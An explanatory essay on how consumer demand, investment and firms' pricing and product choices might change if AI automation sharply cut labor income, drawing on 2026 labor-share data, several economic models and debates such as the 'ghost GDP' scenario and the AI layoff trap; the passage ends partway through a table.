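# Consumer Demand and Product Markets if Automation Ends Most Labor Income

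## How wages and capital income become consumer spending

Most households pay for what they buy with their wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do most paid work, wages could shrink to a small part of national income, and owners of machines, land and companies could receive most of the rest. Economists studying this possibility ask how much households would spend in total, which goods they would buy, and how firms would change their prices, their quality and the products they develop. These economists assume the collapse in labor income rather than forecast it. Some of the effects they describe would occur only if wages fell close to zero, but a large fall would be enough to cause others.

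### Output is income

The value of a country's output equals the income earned from producing it. If a shopper pays $5 for a loaf of bread, about $2 might go to the bakery's staff, $1 to its landlord and its bank, and $0.50 to its owner. The remaining $1.50 pays the mill for flour, and the mill divides it among its own workers, lenders, owners and suppliers. When these payments are traced all the way back to the wheat farm, the full $5 has become wages, rent, interest or profit, apart from what the government takes in tax.

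Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending on final goods and services, and gross domestic income adds up the incomes from producing them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation and gross domestic income at 4.4%. The two figures differ slightly because they come from different records.

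This identity still holds under automation. However few people a factory employs, the money from selling its output goes to someone. Automation can change who receives that money, and recipients differ in how much they spend and on what. If they spend too little and nobody invests the rest, firms cut production and income falls with it.

Household income has three sources. Wages, in the broad sense economists use here, include salaries and benefits such as an employer's contribution to health insurance. Capital income is income from owning things: profits, dividends, interest and rent. Transfers are payments that a household receives without giving work or capital in exchange, such as child benefit or a basic income. Transfers add nothing to output, since a government collects the money from some people and pays it to others. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies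 for the Times of Transformative AI*, write the total as a sum, here slightly simplified:

disposable income = (1 − τ_K) × capital income + (1 − τ_H) × wages + (1 − τ_AI) × income from AI services + transfers

Each τ is the tax rate on that source of income. The full version also subtracts what foreign owners take out of the country, which matters to any country that rents its AI from abroad. AI earnings are capital income because they go to whoever owns the system, but they have a separate term because fewer people own AI than own other capital.

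US personal income rose by $201.8 billion in October 2026, mainly because pay, government benefits and income from assets grew, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

Profits take longer than wages to become consumer spending. Employers pay wages every week or month, but a company that earns a profit first decides how much to pay its shareholders and how much to keep. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports in *the false panic over workers declining share of income* (2026) that net dividends and interest from private enterprises rose by 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while the income of households and government rose by 72%. Companies kept most of the growth in their profits for reinvestment. These figures show that a rise in profits need not produce an equal rise in anyone's spendable cash. Shareholders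 may still have gained, because they own the retained profits and can sell shares or borrow against them.

### What households do with extra income

The *marginal propensity to consume* (MPC) is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends rather than saves. A family that receives a $100 bonus and spends $80 of it has an MPC of 0.8. The saving rate reported in the news, by contrast, is an average over all income. US households saved 4.1% of their disposable income in October, according to the BEA, but we cannot tell from that average how much of an extra dollar a cleaner or a large shareholder would spend. The economist Imas notes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that historical estimates put the MPC of wealthy owners below that of workers, because the owners have already met many of their wants.

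An *Engel curve* shows how much a household spends on a good at each level of income. When a family's income doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, its grocery bill might rise from $6,000 to $8,000 and its holiday budget from $1,000 to $5,000. The grocery curve flattens as income grows, while the holiday curve steepens.

Curves of different shapes produce *non-homothetic demand*, meaning that the mix of goods changes with income as well as the amount. For example, a student who starts her first job switches from instant noodles to restaurant meals rather than buying three times as many noodles. For convenience, many economic models assume instead that a household with ten times the income buys ten times as much of everything. Under that assumption, moving income from workers to owners would not change the mix of goods.

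*Satiation* is the point at which a household wants no more of a good, however cheap it is. A household with one working dishwasher has no use for a second, even a free one. Imas borrows another example, artificial light, from the economist Luis Garicano. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000. Once every room was bright, people spent the savings on other things rather than buying 40,000 times as much light, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy. Satiation with one good is common, but it is a much stronger assumption that people could be satiated with everything at once. Imas doubts it, pointing out that air conditioning, foreign travel and video games all gave people new things to want.

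### How automation lowers the labor share

The *labor share* is the part of national income that people receive for work, as wages and benefits. A barbershop that has $1,000 left each day after buying supplies, and pays its barbers $600, has a labor share of 60%. For a whole economy, the labor share equals hourly pay divided by the value of output per hour. It falls whenever that value grows faster than hourly pay, even if both are rising.

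Automation moves tasks from people to machines. When software takes over a firm's bookkeeping, customers still cover the cost of bookkeeping in the price of the product, but the money goes to the software's owner instead of a bookkeeper. The firm switches because software lowers its costs, and lower costs let it sell more. Output rises, and the share that goes to employees falls. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes such "artificial labour" as resembling labor in production and capital in accumulation. It does an employee's work, but someone can own it, buy more of it and collect its earnings.

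How far labor's share of income falls depends mainly on whether people remain necessary. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, output requires physical capital and cognitive work, and either people or AI can supply the cognitive work. If AI is a tool that needs a person to operate it, people become the scarce input as AI becomes abundant, and labor keeps a stable share of income while the share paid for AI falls toward zero. If AI can perform every essential task alone, people compete with something whose supply keeps expanding. Physical equipment, including chips and robots, then becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income rises toward 100%.

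A fall in the labor share can affect people who rely on wages for their spending in very different ways. The figures below are invented, with prices and the number of households held fixed.

| Case | Output | Total wages | Capital income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Falling labor share, rising wages | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Falling total wage bill | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
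| Wages near zero | 200 | 2 | 198 | 1% |

With a *falling labor share and rising wages*, owners' incomes grow faster than workers', but workers still have more to spend than before, so firms that sell to them keep their customers. Imas illustrates this with an island whose inhabitants live on fish and coconuts. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, where they still earn wages. They may live better than before because fish is now cheap.

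With a *falling total wage bill*, wages across the economy add up to less than before, so wage earners as a group can buy less unless prices fall or transfers make up the loss. Average pay is a poor guide to whether this is happening. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a human keeps it as long as at least one task still needs a human. As automation spreads, it reduces the number of jobs and total pay in the same proportion, so average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same. If AI also makes the remaining workers more productive, their pay can rise. Average hourly wages could therefore hold steady or rise for years while total wages fell.

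*Wages near zero* corresponds to the point in the island example when a machine takes over the coconut harvest too, leaving the workers with no other work. Nearly all private spending power then comes from ownership, and anyone without capital depends on transfers or other people's generosity. Most popular accounts of full automation describe this case, although it is the furthest from anything in the data.

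### The United States in late 2026

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). In the annual series *Shares of gross domestic income*, from the Federal Reserve database FRED, employees' share was 49.5% in 1929, peaked at 58.4% in 1970, and fell to 53.3% in 2019 and 51.9% in 2024. If the rest of 2026 is similar to the year so far, it will be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of gross domestic income.

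The other half includes shareholders' profits, but also the earnings of the self-employed, rents, taxes on production and the wear and tear of equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a narrower measure that covers nonfarm businesses and counts part of self-employed people's income as labor income. That measure was also at a record low, 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had reached 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

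The labor share is a poor measure of how well workers are doing. During the Great Depression it rose, from 49.5% in 1929 to 52.9% in 1932, because profits fell even faster than pay. In 2026 it fell although unemployment was only 4.0%, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Output per hour was 2.9% higher in the first quarter than a year before, and inflation-adjusted hourly pay was 1.4% higher, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the economic research arm of the job site Indeed. Real hourly wages have risen 3% since the end of 2019 and profits 50%, according to a comparison by the journalist Greg Ip quoted in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Since total pay was still growing in October, the United States belongs in the first of the three cases, a falling labor share with rising wages.

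It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the fall in labor's share of income. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes part of the productivity gains behind the fall to AI. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the gains so far predate AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, finds that the decline since the pandemic resembles earlier ones in that it took place within industries, with little or no contribution from shifts of activity between them. That finding cannot rule AI out, because automation would also work within industries. But employees' share of gross domestic income had already dropped to 51.7% in 2022, before many firms used generative AI, and it was no lower two years later.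 AI could therefore have contributed only to the further decline of roughly two percentage points since 2024.

Capital is spread far less evenly than earnings from work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They attribute the difference to the fact that each person has only one brain to hire out, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs.

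Because capital ownership is concentrated, a shift from wages to capital income makes household incomes more unequal even if ownership doesn't change. In Growiec and colleagues' formula for the spread of incomes, the contribution of unequal ownership is proportional to the square of capital's share of income, so it would quadruple if that share doubled from 40% to 80%.

### Whether the collapse will come

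Labor income has not collapsed, and economists disagree on whether it will. Growiec and colleagues expect labor's share of income to fall sharply once AI can do every essential task and becomes cheaper to run. Imas considers a smaller fall, concentrated in certain sectors, more realistic, because people keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence, personal trust or legally mandated human judgment.

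### What firms decide

Two further terms describe the seller's side. A *markup* is the price of a good divided by the cost of making one more unit, so a cup of coffee that sells for $4 and costs $1 to make has a markup of 4. A *fixed cost* is a cost that a firm pays once, however many units it sells; recording a song costs the same whether ten people or ten million listen to it. Both tie a firm's plans to the incomes of its customers, and a bicycle maker shows how:

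- How much to produce. The firm builds as many bicycles as it expects people to buy, and it leaves machines idle if they cannot pay.
- Which goods to make. Commuters with modest wages want sturdy city bicycles, and wealthy hobbyists want carbon racing frames.
- What price and quality to offer. The firm can fit cheap brakes and live on a thin markup, or fit better ones and charge fewer buyers much more.
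- What to invent. A new electric motor that costs $10 million to design adds $10 to the cost of each bicycle if a million people buy one, and $10,000 if only a thousand do.

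## Whether total spending falls when wages disappear

In the early 1950s Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, toured a new Ford engine plant in Cleveland where machines did much of the work. By Reuther's account, a company official pointed at the machines and asked how he planned to collect union dues from them. Reuther asked how Ford planned to sell them cars. The writer Martin Ford later extended the point to the whole economy in *The Lights in the Tunnel*. In a passage that Imas quotes, he argues that the people who buy what firms make depend on jobs for their income, so a mass-market economy that automates most jobs must eventually decline.

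Economists have two answers to Reuther. The older one is Say's law, named after Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist of the early nineteenth century who argued that producing goods creates the income needed to buy them. Although a machine buys no cars, its owner collects the money from the cars it makes and can spend it on a car, a yacht or another machine. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) quotes a modern version from Gerard MacDonell, founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, who says income "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it".

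The first half of MacDonell's sentence is an accounting identity, so it always holds, but the second half is a claim about behavior. John Maynard Keynes rejected that claim in the 1930s and based the other answer on its being false. If income moves to people who spend little of it, and nobody borrows or invests the rest, firms cannot sell everything they can make. They then produce less, and incomes fall too. The dispute is therefore about what owners do with the money they don't spend on consumption.

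### A model in which output falls

Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. After someone invents self-operating nets, the fishermen move to the coconut groves. Once machines harvest the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 items a day, though the machines could supply 10,000.

Forecasts of AI-driven growth rarely allow for a fall in total spending. Many rest on Hulten's theorem, which values an improvement in any input by that input's share of total costs. If labor in some industry accounts for 10% of GDP, making it free adds about 10% to GDP. This calculation assumes that the economy then sells all it can produce. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, found virtually no growth model of AI that included a shortage of demand, and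 built one.

Imas's model is simpler. It reduces to one formula:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average MPC)

The average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) weights the workers' MPC by labor's share of income and the owners' MPC by the rest. Imas assumes an MPC of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners, and lets the labor share fall from 60% to 5%. In this scenario, AI also cuts prices by 30%, which raises baseline consumption, the amount households buy whatever their income, from 38 to 40.

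- Before: the average MPC is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62, and output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100.
- After: the average MPC is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, and output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

The division represents a chain of purchases. Before automation, a dollar spent at the grocer's becomes income for the grocer, the staff and the suppliers, who spend 62 cents of it. The people who receive the 62 cents spend 38 cents of that, and so on until the original dollar has produced $2.63 of output. After automation, most of the dollar goes to owners, only 23.5 cents is spent in the second round, and total output is $1.31. Each dollar of baseline spending therefore supports about half as much output as before, and cheaper goods have added only two units of baseline spending to offset this.

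Putting other labor shares into the same formula shows how far the collapse has to go before output falls.

| Labor share | Average MPC | Output if baseline consumption is 40 | Baseline consumption needed to keep output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | 105 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 89 | 45 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 77 | 52 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 61 | 66 |
| 5% | 0.235 | 52 | 76.5 |

With these numbers, output drops below 100 once the labor share falls under about 57%, so this version of the model produces a slump long before wages disappear. That fits poorly with US history, since employees' share of income has dropped by more than six points since 1970 while the economy has grown severalfold.

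Three assumptions produce the result. The most visible is satiation. When prices fall by almost a third, households add only 5% to their baseline purchases, but they would have to double those purchases for output to stay at 100. Imas also sets investment to zero, so whatever owners save drops out of demand. Finally, he lets demand alone set output, so firms facing weak sales leave machines idle instead of cutting prices until everything sells. He defends this last assumption only for the short run. Prices stay above zero in any case, since even a firm with no payroll pays for energy, land and materials.

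The model overstates demand in one respect. Workers who receive 5% of an output of 52 earn 2.6 in total. If most households are workers, they must account for most of the 40 units of baseline consumption, and they could pay for it only by running down savings, borrowing from the owners or receiving transfers. Without continuing loans or transfers, the baseline would shrink too. Imas compares his mechanism with "indebted demand", the theory of Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, in which shifting income from borrowers to savers weakens spending because borrowers spend more of each dollar.

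### What happens to the money that owners save

Once investment is included, output equals consumption plus investment, and saving does not have to reduce demand. An owner who leaves $1 million unspent usually lends it or buys shares with it. As savings pile up, lenders compete for borrowers and interest rates fall. A warehouse that would lose money if its builder borrowed at 6% may be profitable at 2%, so a firm borrows the million and builds it. Spending has moved from groceries to warehouses without falling in total. If this worked without limit, Say's law would hold even in an economy with almost no wages.

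Lower interest rates can fail to turn all of owners' saving into investment for two reasons. First, a central bank cannot push interest rates far below zero, because savers can always hold cash, which pays zero. If firms would borrow everything that owners want to save only at a rate of −3%, rates will not fall far enough, a situation economists call a *liquidity trap*. Second, firms can run out of projects to invest in. A shoe company with half its machines idle has no reason to buy more, even with an interest-free loan.

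Imas uses a second example to show how much investment the economy would need. Output starts at 100, with firms investing 15 and households consuming 85. With the earlier MPCs, 62 of those 85 depend on income and 23 are baseline. When the labor share falls to 5%, the income-dependent part drops to 23.5, so even at full output households would buy only about 47. Investment would have to make up the rest of demand, more than half of output. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP in most years since the mid-2000s, which shows that a country can sustain a very high rate for a long time, though the Chinese state directed much of the investment and foreigners bought a good deal of the output.

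If firms instead keep investing 15% of their sales, output falls to about 37, compared with 52 in the example without investment. Output is lower because investment here depends on sales. When sales weaken, firms order less equipment, equipment makers lose income, and the stock of machines eventually shrinks along with output.

Imas chose numbers for a near-total collapse. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find that a much smaller change can cause a slump. In their model, 90% of households are workers who spend all their pay, and the other 10% own the capital. The richer the owners get, the more they value wealth for its own sake, so they save a growing share of their income. AI then raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% over a few years, and raises what the economy could produce at full employment by 10%.

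If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, actual output falls by about 7%, in the ratio of the old capital share to the new one (40 to 43). Workers lose nearly 12% of their income because they get a smaller share of a smaller total, while capital income doesn't change. Investment doesn't make up for the lost demand, because the prospect of weaker sales cancels the incentive from cheaper machines. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the effect on other firms' customers.

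If the central bank instead sets rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Rates even have to rise for the first few years, while firms are buying the new machines. Workers' consumption dips at first and then passes its old level. In the early years, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so the adjustment comes through higher prices. A central bank could therefore face fast productivity growth, a weak job market and inflation at once.

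Once firms slow their purchases of machines, workers' spending is still weak, and the interest rate needed for full employment falls below its starting level. Whether it reaches zero depends on where it started. Fornaro and Wolf first assume that savers earn 5.5%, the return on capital, and the rate stays well above zero. When they instead assume that safe bonds pay five percentage points less than capital, the economy falls into a liquidity trap. Unemployment rises, firms invest less, and the economy loses some of its productive capacity. A small fall in the labor share can therefore cause a liquidity trap if interest rates are already near zero. In February 2026, MacDonell thought the United States was far from that point because the Federal Reserve still had room to cut rates, and he judged that supply was limiting the economy more than demand.

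Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, and they leave out anything AI might do besides replacing labor. If AI also sped up scientific discovery, the prospect of growth would encourage firms to invest and owners to spend. But the shortfall in spending that central banks would have to offset grows as wages fall. A three-point fall in the labor share is a problem for monetary policy in an economy with low interest rates. If the share fell from 60% to 5%, it is hard to see how cutting interest rates could make up the shortfall from any starting point of recent decades.

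### Investment without mass consumers

If investment has to replace consumption, someone must want the things firms invest in. Marxist economists argued over this more than a century ago. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, claimed that capitalism could do without mass consumption. As long as industries grew in the right proportions, he said, iron could be made into machines that mined more ore and made more machines. In 1905 he imagined an extreme case in which a single remaining worker ran all the machinery. Output would consist of new machines and whatever the capitalists wanted to consume, and he thought the system would keep expanding undisturbed.

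In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), the Polish-German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg attacked the idea that companies could sustain demand by buying from one another. She questioned why any capitalist would take part, even if the sums added up. A company builds a steel mill because it expects customers for steel. If its only customers are other companies building mills for the same reason, the production serves no one. She concluded that capitalism depended on buyers outside it, such as peasants and colonies.

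Tugan-Baranovsky was right about the arithmetic, since income of 200 can consist of 40 in consumer goods and 160 in machinery. Luxemburg's objection concerns motive, and it is strongest when owners want nothing further for themselves. An owner who wants a private space program, an army or a longer life gives the mines and robot factories a final customer, even without a mass market. But an owner who only wants to be richer can bid up the price of existing shares and land without ordering any new machines. The owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model behave in roughly this way, which is one reason their economy can slump even though its richest members always want to accumulate more.

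Edhan and Hellman take up a narrower question, whether automation could pay for itself. At present some of the money behind new machines comes from workers' savings, for instance through pension funds, and automation erodes that source by cutting wages. They define "breakaway" as the point where it no longer matters:

breakaway surplus = saving out of capital and AI income − cost of maintaining and extending automation

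Suppose, with invented figures, that owners of machines and AI receive 150 a year and save 40% of it, or 60. Replacing worn-out equipment and keeping the AI systems up to date costs 45, and automating the next batch of tasks costs 10. That leaves a surplus of 5, so automation can continue without any money from workers. Edhan and Hellman show that the surplus persists only if each further step of automation brings in enough new saving to cover its own added cost. That may get harder, because in their basic version the cost of a step rises as fewer tasks are left to people. A step of the same size costs five times as much when machines do 90% of tasks as when they do half. But owners' savings can grow even when a step lowers total output, because it moves income from workers to the owners of AI.

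Breakaway could come well before full automation, while people still do much of the work, and it would make Tugan-Baranovsky's economy financially possible. But in Edhan and Hellman's equations, firms can always sell what they make and savings automatically become investment. The equations show that the owners could afford to keep building, but they don't address Luxemburg's question of whether the owners would want to.

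The opposite danger is that an economy without wages would save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell and colleagues describe an economy where people work and save when young and live off their savings when old. Software developers are in demand at first, but as their code lasts longer, firms reuse it and need fewer developers, and wages fall across the economy. The young then save less, and since their savings finance the machines, the stock of machines shrinks. In the simulation that Imas recounts, national income first rises by 7.8% but ends up 4.2% below where it began, with 65% less capital and 25% lower wages.

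This happens when the saving rate is 0.2, but at 0.85 the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Each period in the model is 30 to 40 years long, so governments and pension funds would have time to react. The result also relies on income moving from people who save to people who spend, whereas in Imas and in Fornaro and Wolf it moves the other way. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others, so too little demand seems more likely than too little saving when a few people own the capital. Too little saving would be the more serious problem if the owners were mostly retired people living off their wealth.

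Consumption can also fall without factories sitting idle. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets prices adjust freely and still finds a scenario in which automation leaves households consuming less, and the economy holding less capital, than with no automation at all. In this scenario, low-skilled workers are heavily exposed, few people own the gains, and moving up to skilled work becomes harder. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that AI makes older equipment obsolete. At the level of automation that firms choose, capital wears out about three times as fast as before. Bayraktar treats the scenario as a stress test. With higher productivity, broader ownership and less obsolescence, consumption and capital both rise. US data on AI adoption, ownership and spending habits put the country close to the boundary between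 the two outcomes, so the data do not settle which one to expect.

The construction of AI data centers is the closest thing today to investment-led demand. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, put capital spending on AI at $650 billion in February 2026, or 2% of US GDP, and reported plans for about 2,800 data centers in the United States. Companies were using past profits and other people's savings to buy concrete, turbines and chips, as Say's law requires.

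But AI spending is only about 2% of output, while investment in Imas's example has to rise by more than 35% of output. The AI boom is also a poor test of an economy without consumers. Builders and electricians earn wages from it, and Citadel Securities credits it with a pickup in construction hiring. The companies are also building in the expectation of selling AI services to businesses that mostly still depend on households with jobs.

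### The "ghost GDP" scenario

The argument reached a wide audience in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James Van Geelen, the founder of the investment research firm, and the entrepreneur Alap Shah co-wrote the essay, according to Brady (2026) in Fortune. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and labeled it a scenario, not a prediction. Stocks fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that, for the first time, a self-published work of fiction might be partly to blame for a market dip.

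In Citrini Research's scenario, companies lay off white-collar staff and spend the savings on AI. As the AI improves, they lay off more. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber at $45,000. The laid-off workers were the ones buying the houses, holidays and restaurant meals. By mid-2028, unemployment is 10.2%, stocks have fallen 38% from their peak, and labor's share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP" because the national accounts record the production, but the money from it "never circulates through the real economy".

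In one of the essay's examples, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million in pay and, with Imas's MPC of 0.9, spend $27 million less. Of that lost pay, $15 million goes to the AI suppliers and the company saves the other $15 million. If the whole $30 million ends up with owners who spend a fifth of it, or $6 million, investment must fill a $21 million gap to keep total spending from falling. If the company instead uses its $15 million to cut prices for ordinary households, the gap is half as large.

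The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone, so ghost GDP in the literal sense cannot exist. He is right. Later in its own essay, Citrini Research describes ghost GDP more carefully, as output "no longer routing through households on the way back to firms". That is possible if owners receive the income and neither consume it nor find anything to invest it in.

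Albrecht also objects that the scenario needs consumer spending to collapse while investment booms, and that hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers would be the opposite of a demand collapse. This objection is less convincing, because consumption and investment can move in opposite directions, and GDP falls if consumption falls by more than investment rises, as it does in the scenario. The data-center spending in the essay is $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year, and the $650 billion that Citadel Securities reported for early 2026 is already within that range. Spending that stays high continues to support the economy, but it would have to grow to offset a new drop elsewhere.

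AI investment would have to grow a lot to offset the lost consumption. Using Imas's marginal propensities to consume, moving ten points of national income from workers to owners cuts consumption by 7% of GDP before any knock-on effects. That is more than three times what companies were spending on AI when the essay appeared, so other investment, government deficits or exports would have to make up most of the difference. A ten-point fall in the labor share is far short of a total collapse, but it could still cause a recession if it happened within four years and nothing offset it.

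The weakest part of the essay is its claim that the spiral has "no natural brake". Albrecht answers that prices are a brake, because services that get cheaper attract more customers. This works well for a single market, but for the economy as a whole it depends on customers' incomes holding up. Citadel Securities suggests another brake: replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, which would push up its price until people were cheaper again for certain tasks. Central banks can also cut rates. Citrini Research dismisses this remedy because tight credit did not cause the layoffs, but in Fornaro and Wolf's model lower rates cure a slump that tight credit did not cause, until rates can't go any lower.

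Citadel Securities argues that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labor, no government response, hardly any investment to absorb the savings, and no limit on computing power, all at the same time. It is right to include government and investment, but near-total replacement of labor is too strict a condition, since Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a change of three percentage points.

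The scenario's argument about debt is stronger. Citrini Research puts American mortgages at about $13 trillion, and lenders made those loans assuming borrowers would keep earning roughly the same income. A product manager whose pay falls by three quarters still owes as much as before, and she cuts her other spending long before she stops paying her mortgage. The argument requires only that many well-paid people lose a large part of their income. When the essay appeared, Citadel Securities saw little sign of such losses in the job market, with unemployment at 4.28%.

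### Why Imas expects output to keep growing

Imas builds a model in which output halves, but concludes that this probably won't happen. He expects the labor share to fall by less than in his example, and he doubts that people with money ever run out of things to want. Owners who have all the food and furniture they can use might still pay for AI companions, virtual reality or treatments that extend life. In the model, firms stop investing because they foresee no customers, but they could instead design new products for the people who hold the unspent money. He also thinks that governments would step in before GDP began to shrink, with more social insurance or a public fund that pays dividends to citizens. He finds it hard to believe that all the assumptions behind the collapse would hold at once, though each might be reasonable by itself.

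The first of these reasons is weaker than the others. In Imas's own example, even a drop in the labor share from 60% to 50% cuts output by a tenth if consumers' wants and investment stay fixed. The economy is protected because neither has ever stayed fixed for long. Imas therefore expects weak demand to keep growth below the more optimistic forecasts without making it negative.

He adds that GDP would not show the damage. If owners did invest enough to keep output at 100 after the labor share fell to 5%, total spending would be unchanged, but workers' spending from wages would fall from 54 to 4.5.

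## Why competing firms cut the wages that buy their products

Henry Ford is often cited as an employer who paid workers well to protect the spending that firms depend on. In January 1914, he raised the minimum pay at his Detroit car factory from about $2.34 to $5 a day for workers who qualified. In the popular story, he did it so that his workers could afford his cars. Ford encouraged that reading. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Did Henry Ford Double His Minimum Wage?* quotes him as writing that "we increased the buying power of our own people" and that they in turn increased the buying power of others.

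Selling cars to its own workers would not have covered the cost of Ford's 1914 raise. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports that the company expected the raise to cost $10 million that year, about half its projected profit. Ford had an average of 12,115 workers in 1914, and a Model T cost $550. If every worker had bought a new car, Ford would have taken in $6.7 million and, at its earlier profit margin of 31%, kept about $2.1 million. To cover the raise, each worker would have had to buy nearly five cars a year.

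A worker who spent 5 cents of each extra dollar on a Ford would have returned less than 2 cents of profit to the company. The other 95 cents would have gone to grocers, landlords, tailors and other sellers. Having few rivals did little to help Ford. It already had 96% of the market for cars costing $600 or less, but its workers spent most of their money on things other than cars.

Ford had a more pressing reason to raise pay. In 1913 more than 50,000 men left a workforce that averaged under 14,000, and a tenth of the workers were absent on a typical day. Annual turnover fell from 370% in 1913 to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, though a recession also made workers less willing to quit. Managers sped up the assembly lines, and profits rose. Raff and Summers conclude that Ford was paying *efficiency wages*, meaning pay above the market rate that recovers its cost because employees work harder and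 fewer leave. Henry Ford called the raise "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Selling cars to employees could not have paid for the raise, but the motive remains in dispute. Raff, in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (published online in 2009), finds several efficiency-wage theories implausible as an explanation.

### The layoff trap

The same arithmetic applies to a layoff. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but loses only the small part of that worker's spending that used to reach it. Other firms bear the rest of the loss. Economists call such an effect on others an *externality*. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University modeled it in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026).

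Their model has one sector of identical firms, each with the same number of tasks, and AI can do any of them. Four quantities determine how much the firms automate:

- s = w − c is the saving per task, where w is the wage and c is the cost of AI.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending that the sector loses when AI takes over a task. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products.
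- N is the number of firms, which share the sector's revenue equally.
- k is the friction in fitting AI into a business. Automating a fraction α of its tasks costs a firm kα²/2 per task, so each further step is harder than the last.

A firm's profit per task is then:

profit = baseline + sα − ℓ × (average α across all firms) − kα²/2

When one firm raises its own α by a percentage point, the average rises by only 1/N of a point, so the firm gains s, loses ℓ/N and pays an extra friction cost of kα. It stops raising α when the gain equals the loss plus the friction cost, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms decided together, the average would rise by the full point and each would lose ℓ, so they would stop earlier, at α = (s − ℓ)/k.

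In the paper's main example, a task costs $1 in wages or 30 cents with AI, so s is 70 cents. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half of their income in the sector, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $1, or 35 cents. There are seven firms, and k is 1. Each firm bears only 5 cents of the lost spending, so it automates 65% of its tasks, compared with the 35% that the firms would choose together.

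Under these formulas, each firm earns 6.1 cents more per task at 35% automation than it would with no automation, while workers' income per task falls from $1 to 75.5 cents. At 65%, the firm's gain shrinks to 1.6 cents and workers' income falls to 54.5 cents, so both are worse off than at 35%.

Firms can also end up worse off than if AI had never arrived. Suppose there is no friction, AI costs 60 cents for a task that a worker did for $1, and workers recover 30% of lost pay and spend all their income in the sector. Automating a task then saves a firm 40 cents and removes 70 cents of spending from the sector, but the firm itself loses only 10 cents of that spending. Every firm therefore automates everything and ends up 30 cents per task poorer. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because automating is profitable for each firm whatever the others do, so a promise to hold back would not last even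 if every firm understood the danger.

### Competition, better AI and falling wages

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms. The paper's formulas give these results when only N changes in the main example:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 cents | 75.5 cents |
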